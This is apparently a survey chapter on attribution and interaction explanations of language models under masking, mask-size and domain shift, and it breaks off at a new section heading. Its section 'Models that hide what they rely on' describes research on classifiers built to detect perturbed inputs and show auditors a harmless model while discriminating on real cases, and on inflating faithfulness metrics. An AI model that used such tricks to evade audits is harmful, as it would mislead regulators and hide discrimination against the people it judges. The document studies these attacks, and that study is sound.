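# Testing attribution and interaction explanations of language models on out-of-distribution inputs

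## Attribution scores, interaction scores and three kinds of distribution shift

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. If a language model rates a film review as positive, the method might return 0.6 for the word "superb", −0.2 for "slow" and almost nothing for "the". An interaction method scores how much several words contribute together beyond their individual contributions. People use both to find out what a model relies on, which sometimes includes words irrelevant to the task. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. One word that influenced its outputs was "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. It appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those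 were in the atheism class.

Most of these methods remove some words, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. The altered text is often out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's behavior on such inputs therefore affects how much the scores mean. An input can be out-of-distribution in more than one way, and distinguishing these ways requires some notation.

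### Features, masks and the value function

A feature is a part of the input that a method scores as a unit. It may be a token (a word or word fragment that the language model processes as one item), a word, a sentence or a whole document. A mask is a choice of which features to keep and which to remove. A text with $n$ features has $2^n$ masks, so with words as features, a twenty-word text has more than a million.

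The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are kept in the text. So $v(\text{all})$ is the output on the original text, and $v(\text{none})$ is the output with every feature removed. The output must be a single number. For a classifier, it is usually the probability of one class or the logit, the raw score from which the network computes that probability.

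This definition doesn't specify what replaces a missing word. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based methods and list three common versions. A single-reference value function puts one fixed filler in every gap, such as a blank token or a vector of zeros in place of the word's embedding (the list of numbers the network uses to represent the word). When every word is missing, the reference can be an empty string, the example that *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives for sentiment classification. A marginal value function draws fillers from some reference distribution and averages the outputs. A conditional value function averages only over fillers that fit the words still present.

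The choice of replacement changes the scores. If "never" is replaced with a blank in "the film never fails to impress", the remaining words read as a complaint. If it is replaced with words that suit the context, the replacement will sometimes be "rarely" or "never" itself, so the output stays more positive and "never" looks less important. Sarpong and Commey point out that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are statistically independent, which the words of a sentence are not. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

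### Scores for single features

The simplest attribution method is leave-one-out, which removes one feature from the full text and records the drop, $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all without } i)$. For $n$ features this takes $n+1$ runs of the model, and every text it uses is nearly intact. However, it can underrate redundant features. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", removing either one alone may barely change the model's output, and then both words score close to zero even though the prediction depends on them.

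LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. It draws many random masks, runs the model on each masked text and fits a surrogate to the results. A surrogate is a simple function, here a linear one, that takes the mask as its input and approximates the model's output on masked versions of one particular text. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

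where $f(z)$ is the model's output on a masked text, $z'$ is the mask written as zeros and ones, and $g$ is the surrogate. The weight $\pi(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the masked text gets further from the original $x$, so nearly intact texts count most. The slopes of $g$ are the attribution scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words with a non-zero slope, so that a person can take in the result.

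Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among the players. Add the features to an empty text one at a time, in some order, and note how far the output moves as each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average move over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

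Here $N$ is the set of all features. The scores sum exactly to $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a linear surrogate also gives Shapley values if each mask that keeps $k$ of the $n$ features has weight $(n-1)/\bigl[\binom{n}{k}k(n-k)\bigr]$. These weights are largest for masks that keep very few or nearly all of the features. In a text of a hundred words, the masks that keep one word have about 25 times the total weight of the masks that keep fifty.

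Banzhaf values average the same differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ but give every subset the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$. A feature's Banzhaf value is therefore the average output over the masks that keep it minus the average over the masks that drop it. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) proved in *Kernel Banzhaf* that a linear surrogate fitted to all $2^n$ masks with equal weight has these values as its slopes. Weighting the masks equally is equivalent to keeping each feature independently with probability 1/2. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes the weighted version, in which each of the other features is kept with some probability $p$, the keep rate. Banzhaf values generally do not sum to $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$, as *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes. For example, if a model outputs 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise, each word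 has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf values sum to 3/4 instead of 1.

Integrated gradients uses no masks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, and for text they suggest embeddings made of zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$ and adds up the gradient, the rate at which the output $F$ changes with each coordinate, along the way:

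$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The gradient at $x$ alone can be zero even when the input affected the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, but the integral includes the earlier rise. The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. However, the points along the line are shrunken embeddings, which generally match no word in the vocabulary. So this method also runs the model on unfamiliar inputs, even though it removes no words.

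### Scores for features taken together

Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, define an interaction as any non-additive effect of several features on an outcome, and their text example is "not good". For two features the size of the interaction is

$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

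The interaction between a pair is zero exactly when the effect of the pair equals the sum of the separate effects. For a larger group, the interaction is what remains of the group's joint effect after accounting for the effects of all its smaller subsets, using alternating signs.

The example below uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", with which *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduces its interaction method. The scores are invented and range from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The other words stay in place throughout.

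| Text | Which of the two words stays | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Her acting ___ ___ to impress | neither | 0.1 |
| Her acting never ___ to impress | "never" | −0.5 |
| Her acting ___ fails to impress | "fails" | −0.7 |
| Her acting never fails to impress | both | 0.8 |

Each word on its own makes the sentence sound worse. "Never" lowers the score by 0.6 and "fails" lowers it by 0.8, so an additive model would predict −1.3 from the baseline of 0.1, which is below the bottom of the scale. The actual score is 0.8, so the interaction is 0.8 − (−1.3) = 2.1.

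Leave-one-out gives "never" a score of 0.8 − (−0.7) = 1.5 and "fails" a score of 0.8 − (−0.5) = 1.3. These sum to 2.8, although adding both words changes the output by only 0.7. The excess of 2.1 equals the interaction, which leave-one-out counts twice because removing either word removes all of it. Shapley values instead give each word half of the interaction, so "never" gets −0.6 + 1.05 = 0.45 and "fails" gets −0.8 + 1.05 = 0.25, which sum to 0.7. (With only two features, the Banzhaf values are the same.) Without the interaction score, a reader can't tell from 0.45 and 0.25 that each word alone pulls the sentence towards a bad review.

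In a longer text, the four values also depend on which of the remaining words are present, and there is no single natural choice. For instance, the weighted Banzhaf interaction in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* averages over the possible choices, keeping each remaining feature with probability $p$.

### Faithfulness, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with plausibility, which is agreement with human judgement. A highlighted phrase can look reasonable to a person even if it played no part in the output. *ERASER* is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer.

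Nobody has direct access to what a large network "really" used, so the usual tests look at the model's confidence. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the top-scored features. In the original definitions of DeYoung and colleagues,

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ only}),$$
$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r).$$

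Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is positive, 80% confident when only the top words are left, and 70% confident when only those words are removed. Sufficiency is then 0.1 and comprehensiveness is 0.2. A good explanation should have low sufficiency, because the chosen words alone nearly restore the original confidence, and high comprehensiveness, because removing those words greatly lowers it.

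Papers differ on whether lower or higher sufficiency is better, which makes scores easy to misread. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, keep the original convention, in which lower is better. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, use $1 - \max(0,\, p(x) - p(r \text{ only}))$, so higher is better. An explanation that scores a good 0.1 under the original convention scores an equally good 0.9 under theirs. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, follow Carton and colleagues. All four papers use the same direction for comprehensiveness.

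Carton and colleagues also correct for what the model predicts on empty input. One of their classifiers, which detected personal attacks in comments, predicted "no attack" even when given no text. For a harmless comment, an explanation containing no words therefore got a near-perfect sufficiency of 0.971 on the higher-is-better scale. Their normalised scores measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness relative to the change in confidence between the full text and empty input. If the model in the earlier example is 50% confident on an empty review, that change is 0.4. The top words alone raise confidence by 0.3 from the empty review, so normalised sufficiency is 0.75. Removing them from the full review lowers confidence by 0.2, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.5.

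How many words count as "top" is arbitrary, so most papers average over several cut-offs. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. On their film reviews, with a classifier from 2019, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093 (lower sufficiency is better), compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores. Attention weights, which control how much the network draws on each token, agreed better than LIME with the passages that people had marked, but had a lower comprehensiveness of 0.129. A more plausible explanation can therefore be less faithful, at least if one accepts comprehensiveness as a measure of faithfulness.

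There is reason to be cautious about both measures, because they are computed by running the model on text with words missing, as are most of the scores. At a 5% cut-off, sufficiency for a hundred-word review depends on the model's output for five of those words.

Another check for surrogates is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output across random masks that the surrogate reproduces. Kang and colleagues also call this faithfulness. A linear surrogate fitted with equal weight to the four scores for "never" and "fails" misses each of them by 0.525 and has an $R^2$ of only 0.19. Adding a term for the pair makes the fit perfect. But a perfect $R^2$ only means that the surrogate matches the model on masked text. It doesn't show whether the model's behaviour on masked text is informative about ordinary text.

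### Masking shift, mask-size shift and domain shift

A sentiment model trained on whole film reviews might receive a hundred-word review that ends with "Her acting never fails to impress".

Masking shift is the difference between masked text and the text in the model's training data. Blanking out half of the review may turn its last sentence into "Her ___ never ___ to ___", which no reviewer would write. Hase and colleagues count an input as out-of-distribution when it does not come from the data distribution used to train the model or, if the model was fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task), the one used to fine-tune it. The masked review meets this definition, so in this kind of shift the model is the object outside its familiar range. The model still produces a number, and $v(S)$ uses that number without adjustment, even though, as Hase and colleagues argue, accidents of training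 such as the random seed may have shaped it. Leave-one-out has a milder form of the same problem, since it blanks only one word at a time.

Mask-size shift is the difference between the masks used to fit a surrogate and the masks on which someone tests or uses it. Suppose an analyst fits a surrogate to versions of the review that keep each word with probability one half. Nearly all of them will keep between 35 and 65 of the hundred words, and the chance that one keeps 95 or more is below one in $10^{22}$. The analyst then uses the surrogate to predict what would happen if only "never" were removed from the intact review. This input is far outside the range on which the surrogate was fitted. The model is, if anything, more reliable on it than on the earlier versions, because a review with one gap looks much more like the model's training data than a review with fifty.

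With the invented scores, adding "never" changes the score by an average of $-0.6 + 2.1p$ if "fails" is kept with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$ this average is 0.45, which is the linear surrogate's slope for "never". The surrogate therefore predicts that removing "never" will lower the score by 0.45, but removing it from the intact sentence lowers the score by 1.5. The model's outputs are the same in both cases, and the figures differ because "fails" is always present in the intact sentence but in only half of the masks. A surrogate with a term for the pair would predict the drop correctly, so the size of the error depends on which interactions the surrogate omits. It is most likely to omit those among larger groups of words, which matter most near the full text. Five given words are all present in only 1 of 32 masks at a keep rate of one half, but in 77% of masks at a keep rate of 0.95.

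Domain shift is the difference between the model's training text and natural text from another source or subject. An example is replacing the film review with a restaurant review that ends "The kitchen never fails to overcook the fish". Chrysostomou and Aletras set up tests of this kind, training models on film reviews and applying them to reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses. The restaurant review has no gaps and reads normally, but "overcook" will have been rare in the training data. As with masking shift, the model is outside its familiar range, while the surrogate is not, since the analyst fits a new one for every text. An explanation can also be faithful when the prediction is wrong. If the model classifies the restaurant review as positive because of "never fails", an attribution that puts the weight on those two words correctly explains the prediction.

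These shifts can also occur together. Most methods explain the output on the restaurant review by masking some of its words, which gives the model masked text from an unfamiliar domain. Fixing one shift does not necessarily fix the others. Training the model on masked film reviews may make it familiar with masked text, but this does not help a surrogate applied far from the masks it was fitted on, or teach the model about restaurant complaints such as overcooked fish.

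## Theoretical arguments about masked text the model never saw

When removing words from a review lowers a classifier's confidence, the classifier may have relied on those words, or it may never have been trained on reviews with missing words. The second possibility is an example of masking shift. Researchers have argued for years about how much masking shift matters, mostly using images, tabular data and toy models. Their arguments also apply to text because they concern the value function $v(S)$, which any method that removes features needs.

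### Lost information and unfamiliar input

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the problem with image classifiers. Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it reached 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with a constant average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images with 90% of the pixels replaced, and these reached 63.53% on test images of the same kind. The remaining 10% of the pixels was therefore enough for most of the original accuracy, so most of the first network's drop must have come from its lack of training on such images rather than from the lost information.

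Comparing attribution methods requires separating the two causes, which researchers could not have done without the retrained networks. If removing one method's top-scored pixels hurts accuracy more than removing another's, the first method may have picked more informative pixels, or removing its pixels may just have produced images less like the training data.

Hooker and colleagues also built a small dataset for which they knew the right answer. Each example is a list $\mathbf{x}$ of sixteen numbers,

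$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and the task is to say whether $z$ is positive. The list $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four places, so only four features carry any trace of $z$. All sixteen contain the shared noise $\eta$. The researchers fitted a linear model and removed features in what they considered the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were a good one. When they refitted the model after each removal, accuracy stayed level until the informative features began to go.

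Hase and colleagues object that, for one trained model, the cause of a drop is unambiguous. The features changed, and this changed the model's output. The output might have been different if the model had seen masked inputs in training, but that would have been a different model from the one being explained.

The sixteen-number dataset illustrates their objection well. A least-squares fit gives the twelve uninformative features non-zero weights because they contain the shared noise, which the model can use them to cancel out of the other four. Setting them to a constant stops this cancellation. The early fall in accuracy therefore correctly showed that the fitted model depended on those features, even though a refitted model could work without them. Although the ranking was the worst possible one for identifying which features carry information about $z$, it was much better for identifying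 which features this model uses.

The ambiguity argument is therefore strongest against inferring from a drop in accuracy that the removed features were informative. It doesn't show that a score for a fixed model is false. The ImageNet figures also come from an extreme case, with 90% of pixels removed, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of removing one word in a hundred.

### What readers expect a score to reflect

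Hase and colleagues reject the ambiguity argument for fixed models, but they still worry about unfamiliar inputs because the resulting explanations are "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is socially misaligned when it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect.

People who hear that a method identifies the "important" words expect its scores to reflect how the model has learned to treat those words as evidence. The training data and the training algorithm may properly influence the scores, because what the model learned depends on them. The scores should not depend on the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples, or on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies that the network has because of its design, before any training. But when an input is unlike anything in training,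 the model has had no data from which to learn how to treat it, so the seed and the prior largely determine the output. Scores that use such outputs therefore depend on factors that readers do not expect them to reflect.

Their example is a sentiment classifier for single words. Someone takes BERT, a language model from 2018, and trains it on a sentiment dictionary in which every entry is one word with a label. To explain a prediction, the analyst replaces the word with BERT's mask token, a special symbol for a hidden word. Because the input has only one word, the altered input is always the mask token alone, and every explanation uses the same number, $f(\text{mask})$. The dictionary has no entry for the mask token, so nothing in it taught the model what that number should be. (BERT did meet the token in its original training, when it learned to guess hidden words, but never with a sentiment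 label.)

Some invented numbers show how much can depend on this. Suppose that two training runs with different seeds give identical outputs for every word in the dictionary, including 0.95 for "superb" and 0.7 for "decent", where 1 is fully positive. In the first run $f(\text{mask})$ happens to be 0.5, and in the second it happens to be 0.8. Leave-one-out then gives these scores:

| Word | Output in both runs | Score if $f(\text{mask})=0.5$ | Score if $f(\text{mask})=0.8$ |
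|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| decent | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The two models give the same output for every word they will ever classify, yet "decent" counts as positive evidence in one and negative evidence in the other. The ranking of the words stays the same because the same number is subtracted from each word's score. In a longer text the ranking might change, since each mask produces a different unfamiliar input and the errors may differ.

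Hase and colleagues apply the same reasoning to sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their remedy is to show the model masked text during training.

I think the first step of this argument is the weakest. A seed affects a network's outputs on ordinary text too, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, so no explanation of a trained network is free of its influence. The difference is only one of degree, because training data constrain the outputs on ordinary text much more than those on masked text. Some readers also want an explanation to include the seed's effects. An engineer debugging a deployed model, for example, may want to know exactly how that model responds to a blank, whatever the cause. The single-word classifier is also the worst case, because masking removes the entire input. The example proves that a seed can reverse the sign of a score without changing any prediction that matters,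 but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in practice.

### Two ways to fill a gap

If blanks and mask tokens cause the trouble, one response is to fill the gaps with something more natural. This has led to a long dispute over two families of value function, whose usual names come from geometry. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes data whose many features derive from a smaller number of hidden factors. The features therefore constrain one another, and real examples occupy only a thin region, the data manifold, within the space of all possible combinations. For text, this region is roughly the word sequences that people actually write.

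An off-manifold value function fills gaps without regard to the context:

$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here $x_S$ denotes the features that are kept, $\bar S$ the positions of the missing features, and $x'$ another example from the data, whose values fill those positions. This is the marginal version from the previous section, and the single-reference version belongs to the same family.

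An on-manifold value function is the conditional version, in which the fillers have to fit the features that stay:

$$v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x')\bigr].$$

Suppose "Francisco" is missing from "flights to San Francisco". An off-manifold function might insert a blank or a random word such as "because". An on-manifold function inserts "Francisco" fairly often, "Diego" sometimes and "because" almost never.

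The main argument for on-manifold values is that they keep the model's inputs within the range its training prepared it for. Frye and colleagues call the alternative a garbage-in-garbage-out problem, and they tested it on synthetic data. They generated examples with twenty features that normally all sit near the same value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of the examples, the first five features sat near the opposite value, and a model learned to flag these outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest scores to those five features. Off-manifold Shapley values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when the features had little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. On-manifold values failed far less often. The off-manifold method fills gaps with values from other examples, which can mix 0s with 1s and create new outliers that the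 model also flags. I think this task is unusually hard on off-manifold values because the model, unlike most classifiers, is trained only to detect odd combinations of features.

Frye and colleagues also proved that if $f$ gives the true probability of a label $y$, then $v_{\text{on}}(S)$ equals $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given only the features that remain. In that case, on-manifold scores describe how informative each feature is about the label. They checked this on survey data about drug use, using a model that predicted from ten yes-or-no features whether someone had taken LSD. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the original model's on-manifold scores.

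Critics see that agreement as a symptom of the problem, because a feature can strongly predict the label even when the model doesn't use it. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The fitted model used only three of the ten features, yet the on-manifold Shapley values for the other seven were all non-zero. With a fixed baseline, those seven values were zero. They point out that in a fairness audit, the on-manifold values could suggest that a model uses a forbidden feature when it doesn't.

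Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows where the credit goes. For a linear model $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the on-manifold Shapley value of the first feature is

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2).$$

If the model ignores $x_1$, so that $\beta_1=0$, its score is still $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$. With $\rho=0.8$, $\beta_2=1$ and both features equal to 1, $x_1$ gets 0.4 and $x_2$, the only feature the model uses, gets 0.6.

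*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a deeper, causal argument for off-manifold values. It distinguishes observing that a feature has some value from setting it to that value. Observing "San" in a sentence is evidence that "Francisco" comes next, but typing "San" into a model's input doesn't make "Francisco" appear there. A program's inputs cause its output, so the way to find out what an input does is to set it and leave the other inputs at their usual distribution. In causal notation, the result is $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$, where $do$ marks a value that someone sets. The paper shows that this equals the marginal average in $v_{\text{off}}$.

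Their argument settles which quantity measures the effect of an input on the output, but it doesn't make the model's outputs on odd inputs any more meaningful. Rozenfeld, who accepts the causal argument and rejects on-manifold values entirely, concedes that marginal averaging can require impossible examples, such as a fifteen-year-old with a driving licence. He treats this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation that researchers can at least partly remedy, but for masked text it is the same problem as masking shift.

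On-manifold values are also difficult to use in practice because they require an estimate of $p(x' \mid x_S)$. Sundararajan and Najmi consider estimating it from only the training examples that match the features still present. They show that when every feature value of an example is unique in the data, all features get equal scores regardless of what the model does, because the only match is the example itself. Single words recur in text, but a particular set of twenty words at particular positions usually doesn't. The fillers therefore have to come from another model that predicts missing words, and that model's errors affect the scores.

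### A negative interaction in an additive model

The dispute has mostly been about scores for single features, but the choice of fillers can completely change the result for interactions. A variant of an example from Janzing and colleagues shows this with a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. The model is additive, and its two features don't interact in the ordinary sense. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both are −1 half the time and 1 the other half. In the example to explain, both equal 1.

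| Features that stay | On-manifold value | Value with a fixed baseline of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Interaction** | **−1** | **0** |

The two columns differ only where $x_2$ stays and $x_1$ is missing. The on-manifold function infers from $x_2=1$ that $x_1$ must be 1, fills it in, and gets an output of 1. The interaction is then $1-1-1+0=-1$. With the fixed baseline, the missing $x_1$ becomes 0 and so does the output, which makes the interaction $1-1-0+0=0$. (Janzing and colleagues use features that are 0 or 1. Then $v(\text{none})$ is 1/2 and the on-manifold interaction is −1/2.)

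Weaker correlation between the features gives a smaller error. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) derives the interaction for any linear model of two normally distributed features. The interaction is always zero with a fixed baseline or marginal fillers. With conditional fillers, and features that have mean 0 and variance 1, it is $-\rho(\beta_2x_1+\beta_1x_2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. For the model that returns $x_1$, with both features equal to 1, this equals $-\rho$.

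If the model does contain an interaction, conditional fillers can reverse its sign. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) gives the example of $f=x_1x_2$, where the two features are again equal but can take any value between −1 and 1. The on-manifold interaction is $-x_1x_2$ plus a constant. When both features are 0.8, a fixed baseline of 0 gives an interaction of 0.64, and conditional fillers give about −0.31.

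Words often predict each other, so an on-manifold explanation can show an interaction between two words when the model uses only one of them. Suppose a model returns 1 if a text contains "Francisco" and 0 otherwise, and we measure the interaction between "San" and "Francisco" in "flights to San Francisco". If "Francisco" follows "San" 40% of the time, and the filler contains "Francisco" 1% of the time when both words are missing, the on-manifold interaction is $1-0.4-1+0.01=-0.39$. With blanks in place of the missing words, it is 0. An analyst who saw −0.39 might conclude that the model treats the two words as partial substitutes, even though its output doesn't depend on "San".

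A defender of the on-manifold answer can compare the model $f=x_1$ with $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$. In the second model the features really are substitutes, and a fixed baseline of 0 gives an interaction of −1. But when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the two models give the same output on every example that can occur. On-manifold values give −1 for both models, and the defender can say this is right because no real input distinguishes the models and the two features carry the same information. The fixed baseline distinguishes the models only by running them on the pair (0, 1), which never occurs.

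The choice between on-manifold and off-manifold values therefore depends on what the interaction score is for. Someone who wants to know how a network combines words needs to distinguish $x_1$ from $\max(x_1,x_2)$, which on-manifold values can't do. Off-manifold values can, but they rely on the network's output for (0, 1). A formula fixes that output in these toy models, but in a trained network it is the kind of output Hase and colleagues worry about, because the network had no training data for such inputs.

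### Models that hide what they rely on

All of this supposes a model that nobody designed to deceive. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined someone who wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier and knows that a regulator will inspect it with LIME or with SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values. Both methods run the classifier mostly on perturbed inputs, meaning altered copies of a real one, and these look different from real data. The deceiver can therefore build a classifier $e$ out of two others:

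$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The classifier $f$ discriminates, and $\psi$ uses only some harmless feature. Real people get decisions from $f$, and the explanation method mostly sees $\psi$.

To decide which inputs look real, Slack and colleagues perturbed every example in a dataset and trained a detector to distinguish the perturbed copies from the originals. They tested the scheme on three datasets, covering 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. In each case $f$ used only a sensitive feature, which was race for the first two and gender for the third. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for 100%, 100% and 91% of held-out examples. In one explanation, the scheme changed the score for race from −0.42 to 0 and the score for the harmless feature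 from 0 to 0.42.

SHAP was harder to fool. When $\psi$ used one harmless feature, the attack displaced the sensitive feature from first place in 84%, 100% and 85% of cases. When $\psi$ used two, success fell to 67% for the defendants and 71% for the communities. The models built to fool SHAP also agreed with $f$ on only 91%, 75% and 80% of real examples, so they changed some of the decisions they were supposed to preserve. When the detector couldn't distinguish perturbed inputs from real ones, the attack failed and both methods correctly ranked race first.

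Masked text should be easy to detect, and Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this to inflate comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They trained a BERT detector to distinguish between an original text, its top-scored words alone, and the text without those words. Their program returned the real classifier's output for the original text, full confidence in the predicted class for the top words alone, and no confidence in that class for the text without them. On film reviews, with attention weights as the scores, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Accuracy on the original reviews did not change, and the explanations typically did not either. Even with randomly chosen words, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the trick.

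These experiments show that a model's outputs on real data constrain its explanation scores very little, so two models can make the same decisions and have quite different explanations. The experiments don't show that ordinary training produces such models, since in both cases the researchers deliberately added a detector and a second set of outputs. An ordinary model could still develop some of this behavior by accident, because its training data don't determine its outputs on perturbed inputs, but neither experiment measures how much.

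Frye and colleagues list resistance to this kind of manipulation as an advantage of on-manifold values, because two models that agree on all possible real inputs have identical on-manifold scores. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its off-manifold score for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero, while its on-manifold scores stayed close to those of the original. Presumably the network had learned to infer sex from other features. In that case, the zero correctly shows that the model doesn't use sex as a direct input, but it is seriously misleading about whether the model treats men and women differently.

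Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, found a gap in this defence. The guarantee covers changes to the model on inputs that never occur. It doesn't cover inputs that are possible but rare, and a deceiver can alter the model there with little risk of detection. Yeh and colleagues call a value function robust if there is some constant $T$ such that, for any two models $f_1$ and $f_2$,

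$$\max_x |f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,p(x) \le \epsilon \quad\text{implies}\quad |v_1(S)-v_2(S)| \le T\epsilon .$$

The condition on the left allows large differences between the models where the density $p(x)$ is low. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the outputs may differ by 1.0 wherever the density is below 0.01. Yeh and colleagues proved that neither fixed-baseline nor conditional value functions are robust in this sense, however large $T$ is.

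Conditional averaging fails because it divides by the probability of the features that are kept. Suppose those features occur together in one text in a million. Each text containing them is at least as rare, so a deceiver can change the model's output by 1 on all of these texts and still meet the condition with an $\epsilon$ of one in a million. The conditional average $v_{\text{on}}(S)$ then also changes by 1, because it covers only these texts. Such cases are common in masked text, since almost any specific set of ten or twenty words is rare.

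Yeh and colleagues also tried this on census data. They trained a network with a deliberate bias by sex, then altered it to reverse the effect of sex on inputs unlike the real data, while leaving over 99% of test predictions unchanged. With fixed or marginal fillers, the average score for sex became negative. On-manifold scores fell less, but still by more than half. Computing these scores required estimating how likely each filler was, so estimation errors, rather than the weakness in the theorem, may explain some of that drop.

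They propose multiplying the model's output by the density, so that $v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$ for a fixed baseline $x'$. This is robust in their sense, and in the census experiment the score for sex hardly changed. But *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) points out that this method explains the product of the model and the density instead of the model. The paper gives an example with two independent, normally distributed features and $f=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ exactly, so the version that averages over baselines gives a score of zero to the only feature the model uses.

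Taufiq and colleagues suggest a compromise that sets the chosen features as Janzing and colleagues recommend but discards any filled-in example that falls outside a region of realistic inputs. Changes to the model outside that region then can't affect the scores. The method was also much less sensitive to correlations between features than other on-manifold methods. But it still gives a spurious interaction for the model that returns $x_1$. If the realistic inputs are those with $x_1=x_2$, then keeping $x_2=1$ rules out every filler except $x_1=1$, and the interaction is −1 again.

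## How the choice of masks changes an interaction score

The interaction between two words can depend on which other words are present. In a twenty-word text, each of the other 18 words can be present or masked, which gives $2^{18}$, or 262,144, possible contexts for a pair. A single score for the pair has to average over these contexts, so it depends on how much weight each one gets.

### Interaction indices as averages over contexts

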